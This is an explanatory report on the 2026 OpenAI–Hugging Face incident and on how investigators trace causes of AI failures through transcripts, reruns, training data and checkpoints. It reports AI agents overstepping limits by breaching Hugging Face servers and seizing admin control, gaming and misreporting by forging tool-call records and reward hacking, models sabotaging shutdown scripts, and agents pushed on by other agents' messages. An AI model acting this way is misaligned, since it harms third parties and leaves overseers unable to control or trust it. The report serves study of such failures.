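Some agents discovered they could use the store to leave each other messages and reach the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board between July 8 and July 13. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran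 on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model.

The agents used login credentials they had found online and several previously unknown software flaws to run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13. It later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

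OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on July 20 and announced this the next day. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on July 24 that other AI executives were pressing the company for details, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, and published it 36 days after announcing its involvement. It still left some matters undisclosed, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

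### Who investigated, and with what access

OpenAI's investigators could look at how the models had been trained as well as what they did in the test. They reviewed chains of thought, actions and final answers from millions of past training and evaluation runs. Outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped check the main findings.

The independent team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt, whom Redwood Research identifies as its chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

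OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, how they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym contributed. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, and OpenAI's own investigation and remedies. It also excluded everything before June 26 and after July 13. METR could not have produced a mechanistic incident report because it had no mandate to look for a training cause and no access to the main model.

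The second and third visits changed METR's findings. METR had planned a two-day visit to OpenAI, and by the end of it had about 285 transcripts. On the second visit, it tried to trace a sample of messages to the agents that had sent them, and most of the senders were missing from its collection. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the collection covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. METR could then link 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the collection. It learned only at this stage that agents had falsified parts of their own records.

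METR could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution and preserved the weights as evidence, but it prevented the kind of reruns that had led Anthropic to withdraw its first account of its models' break-ins. Both reports rely on what the agents wrote and did, and neither cites activations or any other evidence from inside the model.

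The table lists the main causes that the reports propose.

| Proposed cause | OpenAI | METR | How well established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agents could not solve | Named | Named | Strong correlation, untested |
| A mistaken belief about scoring | Named | Named | Inferred from the agents' reasoning, untested |
| A shared package store with a route to the internet | Named | Named | Shown by messages and logs |
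| Warnings that staff did not act on | Named | Out of scope | Warnings shown, effect of acting on them inferred |
| Training that rewarded exploiting the environment | Named | Out of scope | Rewards shown, link to the attack inferred and untested |
| Influence from other agents | Named | Named | Visible in some transcripts, overall effect untested |

### Impossible tasks and an imaginary check

None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%. Yet these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task:

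(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Such a large difference is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't isolate the cause. Agents also work longer on tasks they can't solve, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to join the board. Some agents were allowed far more reasoning than OpenAI gives its customers. Long runs might have led agents to the board even if every task had been difficult but solvable.

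The number of impossible tasks is also unclear. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. If that is right, OpenAI's models must have obtained correct flags on some impossible tasks, presumably by cheating. OpenAI's scoring would not have caught this, because it checked only the flag.

OpenAI could test this explanation by repairing the tasks, or by giving agents a way to stop without penalty, as Anthropic did in its reruns. OpenAI names the lack of a "safe exit" as one driver of the incident and plans to reward agents for stopping safely, but it has not published a comparable experiment.

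The agents also persisted because of a mistaken belief about how they would be scored. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would examine their transcripts and reject flags obtained the wrong way, a check OpenAI had not implemented.

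METR believes the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 were mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. OpenAI's technical report emphasizes the search for solutions more, though the company's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), also describes the preoccupation with scoring.

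The difference matters for prevention because telling agents exactly how their work will be scored might have ended their interest in the scorer, but it would not stop an agent that was looking for answers to steal. Both reports infer these motives from the agents' written reasoning, and METR did not have time to check its classifications in detail. Investigators could learn more by telling agents that nobody will examine their method and counting how many still look for a way out of the sandbox.

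### The package store and the missed warnings

The evidence about the package store is the most direct in either report, because the agents' messages survive and METR could match them to the agents that wrote and read them. Agents shared credentials and techniques, assigned each other work, and achieved some results that METR thinks even a very long-running agent would probably not have achieved alone. If OpenAI had isolated the agents from each other and from the internet, this attack could not have happened.

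OpenAI had already tried a narrower fix, however. Agents had gained administrator control of the store on June 26, and their heavy use of it caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI blocked the route they had used, rebuilt the store and restarted the tests on July 7. On July 8, agents reached the internet by a different route and set up a new message board. In fault-tree terms, OpenAI had blocked one minimal cut set and left others open. The flaw it repaired was not a root cause of the wider problem, since a similar failure followed within two days.

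Staff had also missed several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. After the June 27 alert, staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board but let the test continue. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of the store. The leaders handling that response did not know how significant the agents' messages were.

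In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the shorter account, published the same day, it wrote "should have". Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out this difference in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*. OpenAI admits a mistake in the shorter account, but in the technical report it admits only that the information was available. It has not explained why staff who knew that supposedly isolated agents were communicating did not treat this as serious, and it is still reviewing its procedures.

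OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' chains of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had not been running this system on these tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI already knew about this incident when it improved its monitoring, so the result may overstate how well the system would catch an unfamiliar failure. Someone also has to decide to stop the test after an alert, and the June 27 alert did not lead anyone to do so.

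### Rewards for exploiting the environment

OpenAI's most important evidence about the models comes from their training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test setup, copied the original into its answer and received a reward. In another, an agent had to set the time shown on a social media post, but the practice website offered no way to do this. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time directly and was also rewarded.

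The company then measured how often such behaviour occurred during a training run that contributed to the main model. Agents probed their surroundings for weaknesses more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents passing on data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

Training rewarded this behaviour, and the behaviour became more common. OpenAI's conclusion that the rewards "may have contributed" to the attack is suitably cautious, because OpenAI gives examples of rewarded exploits but doesn't say how many there were, and a model that is getting better at computing might find more weaknesses even if training never rewarded it for using them. A stronger test would compare copies of the model trained on the faulty tasks with copies trained on repaired versions, in a secure replica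 of the original environment.

OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes this was another cause of the message board, because the models generalised from the tool to improvised channels. The main model was also in training while agents were using the earlier board, which might explain why a new one appeared so quickly.

The transcripts aren't enough to settle this. METR followed the agent that started the main July board and found what looks like a fresh discovery. The agent noticed that it could create folders in the store, spent hours experimenting, and only then realised that other agents might read the folders' names. It did not know about an earlier board that other agents had started five hours before. But an agent whose training had made it likely to look for such channels might write the same reasoning. One OpenAI researcher told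 METR that training in collaboration could also explain why agents followed each other's requests, but METR's agreement did not allow it to investigate that possibility.

### Falsified records and an unreliable analyst

An investigation based on transcripts depends on their accuracy. METR found clear evidence in at least 96 of its transcripts, about 7%, that agents had falsified the record of a tool call. The transcript would show one command and its supposed result when something else had run. The agents developed this technique to convince the scorer that they had found their flags legitimately.

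All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, and it saw no sign that agents had rewritten earlier entries. It could not rule out subtler cases, because a successful forgery might leave no trace. The agents seldom wrote about deceiving people, as opposed to automated checks, and showed little interest in altering their chains of thought. This gives some reason to trust the evidence on their motives, though they may have had reasons they never wrote down.

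The two reports appear to conflict on this point. OpenAI states that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors use. METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use different logs, but neither report explains the discrepancy. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking that report's claims was outside METR's remit.

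Some records were also incomplete. METR estimates that it had records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The rest was lost mainly because transcripts ended early or the agents' virtual computers reset. A large group of agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and METR doesn't know why. That makes it hard to say what the agents would have done with the information they were seeking.

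The amount of material was another problem. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading just one million tokens from each of the 1,300 transcripts would take more than 30 years of full-time work.

METR therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which METR could only spot-check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

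They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first analyst might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the action.

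METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. METR could have reduced this risk by giving the same transcripts to a model from another company and having people examine where the two models disagreed. This would not have caught errors that both models made, and OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its confidential data.

METR also acknowledges that it knew harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and what OpenAI could redact. It stands by its conclusions, but a reader can't tell how a team that didn't depend on an invitation would have written the report.

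### An engineering failure or a failure of disposition?

Commentators who agree on the facts disagree about the incident's main cause. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar argues that the underlying problem was weak engineering of the systems around the model. A model can act only through the tools its developer provides, and OpenAI had chosen permissive instructions and software to see what its models could do. Haldar adds that if agents can alter their own logs, conclusions drawn from those logs are suspect.

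OpenAI's experiments give this view some support. The company built a new test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software used in OpenAI's products. If the same weights behave that differently, the operating conditions matter a great deal. However, OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't identify the model it tested, so the result may not apply to the research model it had locked away. It also changed the instructions and the software together, so the experiments don't show which made the difference.

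Mowshowitz says the root cause was reinforcement learning. OpenAI called the incident an outlier that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Mowshowitz replies that some training tasks will always be broken, that developers make models persistent on purpose, and that agents will routinely communicate in future. On this view, patching individual exploits is not enough, because patches don't stop the models from looking for exploits. Mowshowitz also blames OpenAI, and considers the ignored warnings the most alarming of all its failures.

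Several of METR's findings support the emphasis on dispositions. Agents had instructions to use only the specified weakness. They often recognised in writing that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but this rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined the attack. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

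The same models did not always behave this way. OpenAI quotes agents that refused to take part because the attack was clearly unethical. Another agent hesitated because it was unsure whether it had permission, then went ahead when a different agent wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. Training apparently left the models with some reluctance to take part, which messages from other agents could overcome.

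Other models may share the disposition. On July 19, agents running on another internal model used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", a remark quoted in another of Mowshowitz's posts. The remark suggests a wider problem but is too vague to connect that problem with the rewards described in the technical report.

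ndurner gives a more reassuring interpretation in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, citing an expectation that developers will patch each new form of reward hacking, as they did with simpler cheating on coding tests. ndurner also argues that these models remained corrigible, meaning open to correction by people, but warns that a less corrigible successor could hide behind the same kind of cheating.

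Investigators could narrow the disagreement by running the main model in a properly isolated replica with an imitation of Hugging Face. They could give it solvable tasks, a working exit or OpenAI's product instructions, making one change at a time. If a single change stopped the attacks, even when agents later met other obstacles, the operating conditions would explain most of the behaviour. If agents kept looking for new ways out, the model's disposition would matter more. Investigators could then run equally capable models with different training under the original conditions. METR's figure of 95% for the research model can't replace this comparison, because METR doesn't report how many agents OpenAI launched on each model.

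The results might well show that the attack required both the flawed environment and the model's disposition to exploit it. If so, OpenAI could have prevented this attack by fixing either one. But better isolation of OpenAI's test systems would not protect a customer who gives the same model a faulty task and internet access.

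## Finding a cause without looking inside the model

Investigators can look for the cause of a failure without examining a model's activations. They can read what the model wrote before it acted, rerun it with one thing changed, or trace the behaviour back to its training. Each method needs different records, and only some of the methods are fast enough to meet the reporting deadlines lawmakers have set so far.

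### What the model wrote

Investigators usually start with the chain of thought because it is already in the transcript and mostly written in ordinary language. Its value as evidence depends on its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the computation that produced the model's answer or action.

Researchers often test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by asking the model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint added, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. If the model switches to B, the hint evidently caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 found that models frequently followed such hints without mentioning them, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites further work that found unfaithful reasoning in natural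 settings too.

Other research from 2025 was more encouraging. Emmons and colleagues, like Von Arx, found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the task requires it. A model can switch to B without reasoning, but it probably can't plan an attack lasting several hours without it. The chain of thought is therefore likely to be better evidence of how an agent carried out a long plan than of why it was willing to.

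Newer models still don't reliably report what influenced them. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang et al., 2026) tested eleven frontier models on questions to which a user had added a suggested answer. It also tested them on each question four times without the suggestion. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer after seeing it, but at most once in the four runs without it. The models were told to end each answer by naming any outside information it depended on. Nine of the eleven named an influential suggestion in only 1–31% of cases. The other two, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5, did so in 71% and 55% of cases, but they also named the suggestion in 65% and 23% of the cases where it had made no difference.

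These figures are for final answers, which can differ from the reasoning before them. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model to acknowledge such influences in its chain of thought, the chain of thought reached 74% accuracy, but the final answers stayed at 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's chain of thought is less informative than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. It is shorter and more often almost empty. In one test, OpenAI added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason. Astra's final answers did cite the opinion more often than Sol's, so an investigator would want both the chain of thought and the final answer. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as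 a normal way of organising code, while Sol more explicitly described it as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but someone searching transcripts for cheating could easily miss the workaround.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful, each with its own test:

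- The model may settle on an answer and then write reasons for it. Planted hints can reveal this.
- The model may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, while the words don't reflect that computation. Researchers test for this by altering the text and checking whether performance drops as expected.
- The wording may carry hidden information. If the model does worse after researchers paraphrase the text without changing its apparent meaning, the exact words were doing some of the work.

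They found that no leading developer publishes results covering all of these. Settling early, at least, seems common. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares when nine open-weight models settled on an answer internally with when their written reasoning reached it. The two often differed, usually because the model kept writing after it had settled.

A chain of thought is therefore closer to testimony than to a log. Separate software records events in a log as they happen, whereas the model writes its own chain of thought, and the training that may have caused the failure also shaped what it writes. The text can suggest a cause or show that the model had processed a particular fact, such as that its target was a real company. It can't establish that the stated reason produced the action, and the absence of a reason from the text proves very little. Investigators can check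 parts of the text against tool records, although some agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their records.

Investigators can also misjudge an honest chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three AI judges assess other models' analyses of security flaws in code. The judges saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer. For one model, their verdicts matched human verdicts in 42% of cases, while calling every analysis correct would have matched in 53%. Across three models, the judges marked 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. These errors matter because Anthropic and METR delegated much of their transcript reading to AI.

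For this kind of evidence, investigators need the complete raw chain of thought. A developer's summary may leave out hesitation and changes of direction, as Li and colleagues point out, and may make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. Even the raw text can be hard to follow, and METR was sometimes unsure what a passage by OpenAI's agents meant. METR quoted more than 100 raw excerpts in its private report to OpenAI, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. Outside readers can't check those paraphrases against the originals.

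### Rerunning the model with one thing changed

A rerun can test whether a reason the model gave, or one an investigator suspects, affected what the model did. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind used reruns to examine reports that AI models resist being shut down.

The reports came from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. It gave models a series of maths problems and, partway through, warned them that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script and carried on. Palisade's paper on these experiments, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models.

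One possible explanation for the resistance was a drive for self-preservation. Another was that the models had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and nobody had told them which took priority. Clearer instructions should end the resistance if the conflict caused it, but resistance caused by a strong survival drive should persist, especially if the model is about to be deleted.

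The DeepMind researchers tested this on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the task. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. In the last version, the model received the shutdown request after submitting its answers, so it only had to comply.

| Version of the task | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
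| Instruction to allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No clarified instruction, but shutdown comes after the problems are finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, tested in 500 runs each, also stopped resisting when they received the clarified instructions. This is good evidence that conflicting instructions caused most of the resistance in this test. The researchers did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, which a clear instruction might override. The result also doesn't explain why the models favoured the maths problems when the instructions conflicted, a tendency that presumably came from training.

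The experiment also shows how hard it is to change only one thing. When the researchers clarified which instruction took priority, they also told the model to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from clearing up that misunderstanding. Palisade still saw some resistance with its own clarified instructions, and the DeepMind researchers confirmed that those instructions worked less well than theirs. An investigator who had tried only Palisade's wording might have underestimated the conflict's role.

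Randomness limits what reruns can show about rare failures. If Gemini still resisted in 0.3% of runs, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs:

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A failure rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. If a failure happens once in 10,000 runs on average, investigators would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and many more to compare its rate under two conditions. They can save time by starting each rerun just before the failure, as Anthropic did with the break-ins, but they then learn little about what led the model to that point.

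Researchers with full control of a model can sometimes remove the randomness. In a separate experiment on the security analyses, Li and colleagues ran an open-weight model twice on each case without changing anything and got identical text. Any difference after they intervened therefore came from the intervention. Customers who can use a model only through its developer's service usually can't run this check.

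Investigators also need the original system prompt, the sampling settings, the software around the model, and the state of every file and website it used. The DeepMind researchers began before Palisade had shared its code, so they reconstructed the test from published transcripts and checked that the models behaved consistently with them. That was feasible for a short test in a closed environment, but it would be much harder for an agent that spent a day on the live internet, because the pages it visited may have changed since.

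The model may be unavailable, like the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. Developers also routinely replace older models. A newer version isn't a reliable substitute, because its training may have removed the tendency investigators are looking for or added others.

### A reward for goblins

Reruns can show what triggers a behaviour, but investigators have to look at training to find out why the model was prone to it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is one of the clearest public accounts of a developer doing this. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit was harmless, but OpenAI had not intended it and at first didn't know what caused it.

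In November 2025, OpenAI first measured ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, while investigating complaints that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The company didn't find this especially alarming.

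The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI checked which users were seeing them. ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, and the "Nerdy" one accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others:

(0.667 / 0.025) ÷ (0.333 / 0.975) ≈ 78

The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. But mentions of goblins had increased from one model to the next, so OpenAI also suspected its training. It used Codex, its programming agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs on the same tasks that didn't. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it favoured the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked.

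This still didn't explain goblins in ordinary responses, because OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt. The company tracked the habit during training with and without that prompt, and found that it grew by nearly the same proportion in both cases. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's other behaviour.

It also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Earlier models can write some of those examples, so the next model can copy a habit that reinforcement learning rewarded in an earlier one.

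The comparison of rewards is strong evidence because it holds the task constant. The evidence for the spread is weaker. Some other change in training could have made goblins more common with and without the Nerdy prompt, and OpenAI did not report training a copy of the model without the reward to test this. In response to its findings, OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so if goblins disappear from later models, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

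GPT-5.5's behavior gives some further support to OpenAI's explanation. The model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, as one would expect if the habit had passed into its training data. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of the creatures.

About four months passed between the first measurement and mid-March 2026, when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, though the company may not have been investigating the whole time. Mentions of goblins were unusually easy to measure because a program can count a word. To measure recklessness, someone would have to define it and then judge each output. An investigator would also need the records that OpenAI used here, including the outputs from training, the reward for each, the fine-tuning data, and usage figures for each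 personality.

### When no single example is to blame

OpenAI could search its data for goblins because the examples visibly contained them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where such a search would have failed. The researchers asked OLMo 3, a language model with publicly available training data and intermediate versions, 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly. They then challenged each answer with a message such as "That's wrong!" and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one.

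Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a training stage in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one of them marked as better. The model gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after it. Of the about 260,000 pairs in the dataset, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model wrongly giving in. Removing up to 60,000 of the pairs that seemed most responsible for the increase had little effect.

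The cause was the choice of models that had written the answers. In nearly half of the pairs, a large model had written the answer labeled better and a much smaller model had written the one labeled worse. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to a challenge, and this difference apparently had a faint effect on thousands of their ordinary answers. OLMo 3 gave in 35% of the time when Blank and colleagues trained it on these pairs alone, and 0.6% of the time when they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers counted as better. Because the text was the same in both experiments, this is very strong evidence that the labels mattered.

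No small set of examples was responsible in this case, so a law that required developers to identify "the responsible training data" would fit it badly. An investigator would need to know which models generated the data, how developers labelled it, and what the model was like before and after each stage.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used several other tests of sycophancy on three open models. It found that the models already had much of the behaviour by the end of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and that training on preferences often added little or nothing. This is compatible with Blank and colleagues' finding, because the tests and the training were different. Blank and colleagues also found that another model, Tülu 3, became slightly less likely to give in during its original DPO stage, but more than twice as likely when they replaced the data with pairs from a large and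 a small model. A developer therefore can't assume that a cause established for one model applies to another, even when the behaviour has the same name.

Because retraining is expensive, researchers have developed influence estimates, which are meant to identify the responsible training examples without retraining the model. Most compare the change that training on an example would make to the model's weights with the change that would make the behaviour more likely. If the two changes point in a similar direction, the example gets a high score.

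*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested these estimates on a small model whose behaviour had a known cause. During reinforcement learning, Nautiyal gave a bonus to some early outputs that contained the nonsense word "QZXBT", and the model learned to produce the word when it saw "frobnitz". The estimates found the training steps with those outputs more than four times as often as chance would. But ranking the steps by the size of the weight change they called for did about as well, without using any information about the behaviour. The estimates were mostly finding the steps where the model was learning a lot. The estimates for individual outputs also changed from one training run to the next, and even between fresh samples from the same model.

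Retraining showed the cause much more clearly. In a closely matched experiment, Nautiyal retrained the model three times without the outputs that had received the bonus. The share of test prompts that produced the nonsense word fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Leaving out the same number of other outputs, chosen at random, made no difference.

Retraining a single copy can still give a misleading result. Three of Nautiyal's training runs had identical settings apart from the random draws, yet the models produced the word in response to 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. A developer who trained one copy with a suspected cause and one without it could mistake that variation for an effect of the suspected cause.

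The research also shows that a developer could keep apparently complete logs and still be unable to show what its model had learned from. Nautiyal's training logs contained only hashes, short codes that identify a text without preserving it, so the study of individual outputs had to use newly generated ones.

### Comparing successive versions

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Investigators can test these checkpoints in sequence to find out when a tendency appeared, without retraining the whole model.

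*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's o3 without looking inside it. The study used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run without safety training to test whether the model increasingly did what it believed its grader (the program that scores its outputs) would reward. Ordinary tests can't show this, because the grader usually rewards what the developer wants.

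The researchers therefore trained copies of each model on thousands of invented documents to give them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and another learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task by breaking that promise.

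The late checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of runs if it had learned that the grader would reward finishing the task, and in 9% if it had learned that the grader would reward honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late checkpoint already broke its promise in close to 87% of runs before it saw any of the documents, so the large effect came from teaching it that honesty would be rewarded.

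To check whether later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, Højmark and colleagues also tested conflicts over coding style between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The model's response to these changed comparatively little during training, while its preference for the grader grew, though this growth was smaller and less certain in two of the four main coding tests. The results support the view that reinforcement learning made o3 more responsive to its grader. They don't show which tasks or rewards were responsible, because there was no second training run with different ones.

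An earlier study, published by Anthropic in November 2025, started with a suspected cause and looked for its effects. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that had learned to reward hack. Højmark and colleagues cite the study as evidence that training on overt reward hacking can increase misaligned behaviour in situations unlike those in training. It is therefore reasonable to suspect reward hacking when a model misbehaves in a new setting, including in OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins, but the developer would still have to test whether it caused that particular failure.

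### What fits within a legal deadline

Companies and researchers seldom publish how long their investigations took or what they cost, so the last column of the table gives rough estimates based on the cases described so far. These estimates assume that the developer has kept the necessary records.

| Method | Evidence on time or cost | Likely time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Anthropic published its first account a week after starting its search. METR published four weeks after its first visit and used about $400,000 worth of model access. | Days for a first account, weeks for a careful one |
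| Rerunning a short task | A participant in a training project set out to replicate the shutdown experiment in one week. | Days |
| Rerunning long agent tasks | Anthropic corrected its account six weeks after publishing it. | Weeks |
| Comparing checkpoints | Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each o3 checkpoint for their coding-style tests. | Days for simple tests, weeks for elaborate ones |
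| Searching rewards and training data | OpenAI took about four months from first measuring the goblins to retiring the Nerdy personality. | Weeks to months |
| Retraining without the suspected cause | Each comparison needs at least one new copy, and preferably several. | Days to months, depending on the stage |

The one-week replication, part of a December 2025 programme run by the AI safety training organisation BlueDot, suggests that simple reruns don't require a large team. The work on o3 was much bigger. Each of the 36 copies trained on about 20 million tokens, or 720 million per checkpoint. The total for all four checkpoints was about 2.9 billion tokens, still far fewer than the trillions used in pretraining.

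The amount of retraining needed to test a suspected cause depends on when in training it arose. When Anthropic found its model writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, it resumed training from a copy saved three days earlier. A developer could test a suspected cause from the last few days of training with a similar amount of retraining. Testing one in the pretraining data could mean repeating the largest stage of training, and few companies would do that for a single incident.

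The 72 hours allowed by New York's and Illinois's laws are enough to establish a sequence of events and perhaps do a first reading of the transcripts. California's 15 days would also allow simple reruns. The EU code's final report is due up to 60 days after the incident is resolved, by which time a developer could have completed longer reruns, compared checkpoints and perhaps retrained part of the model. A search through training data for an unknown cause could easily take longer.

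A short deadline could still be useful if it applied to preserving evidence instead of explaining the failure. Within days of an incident, a developer could save the exact model, its settings and the relevant training records, and list the possible causes it planned to test. It could then report each result as the test finished, including any that ruled out its first explanation.

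## Finding a cause inside the model

While Claude Mythos 5 was attacking real computers, it kept writing that they were simulated. Neither the transcript nor the reruns could show whether its activations also represented the computers as simulated. Interpretability researchers try to answer such questions by looking inside the model. Their methods have suggested explanations for several unplanned failures and helped Anthropic trace at least one to faulty training data. But many of these methods only detect that a concept is present, and researchers need a further experiment to show that it affected what the model did.

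### Detecting a concept

A model's activation at one layer and one token is a list of thousands of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from this list whether some concept is present. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results, and a high total means the concept is probably present. To build a probe for deception, researchers would record activations from texts they had labelled as deceptive or honest, fit the weights, and check the predictions on new texts.

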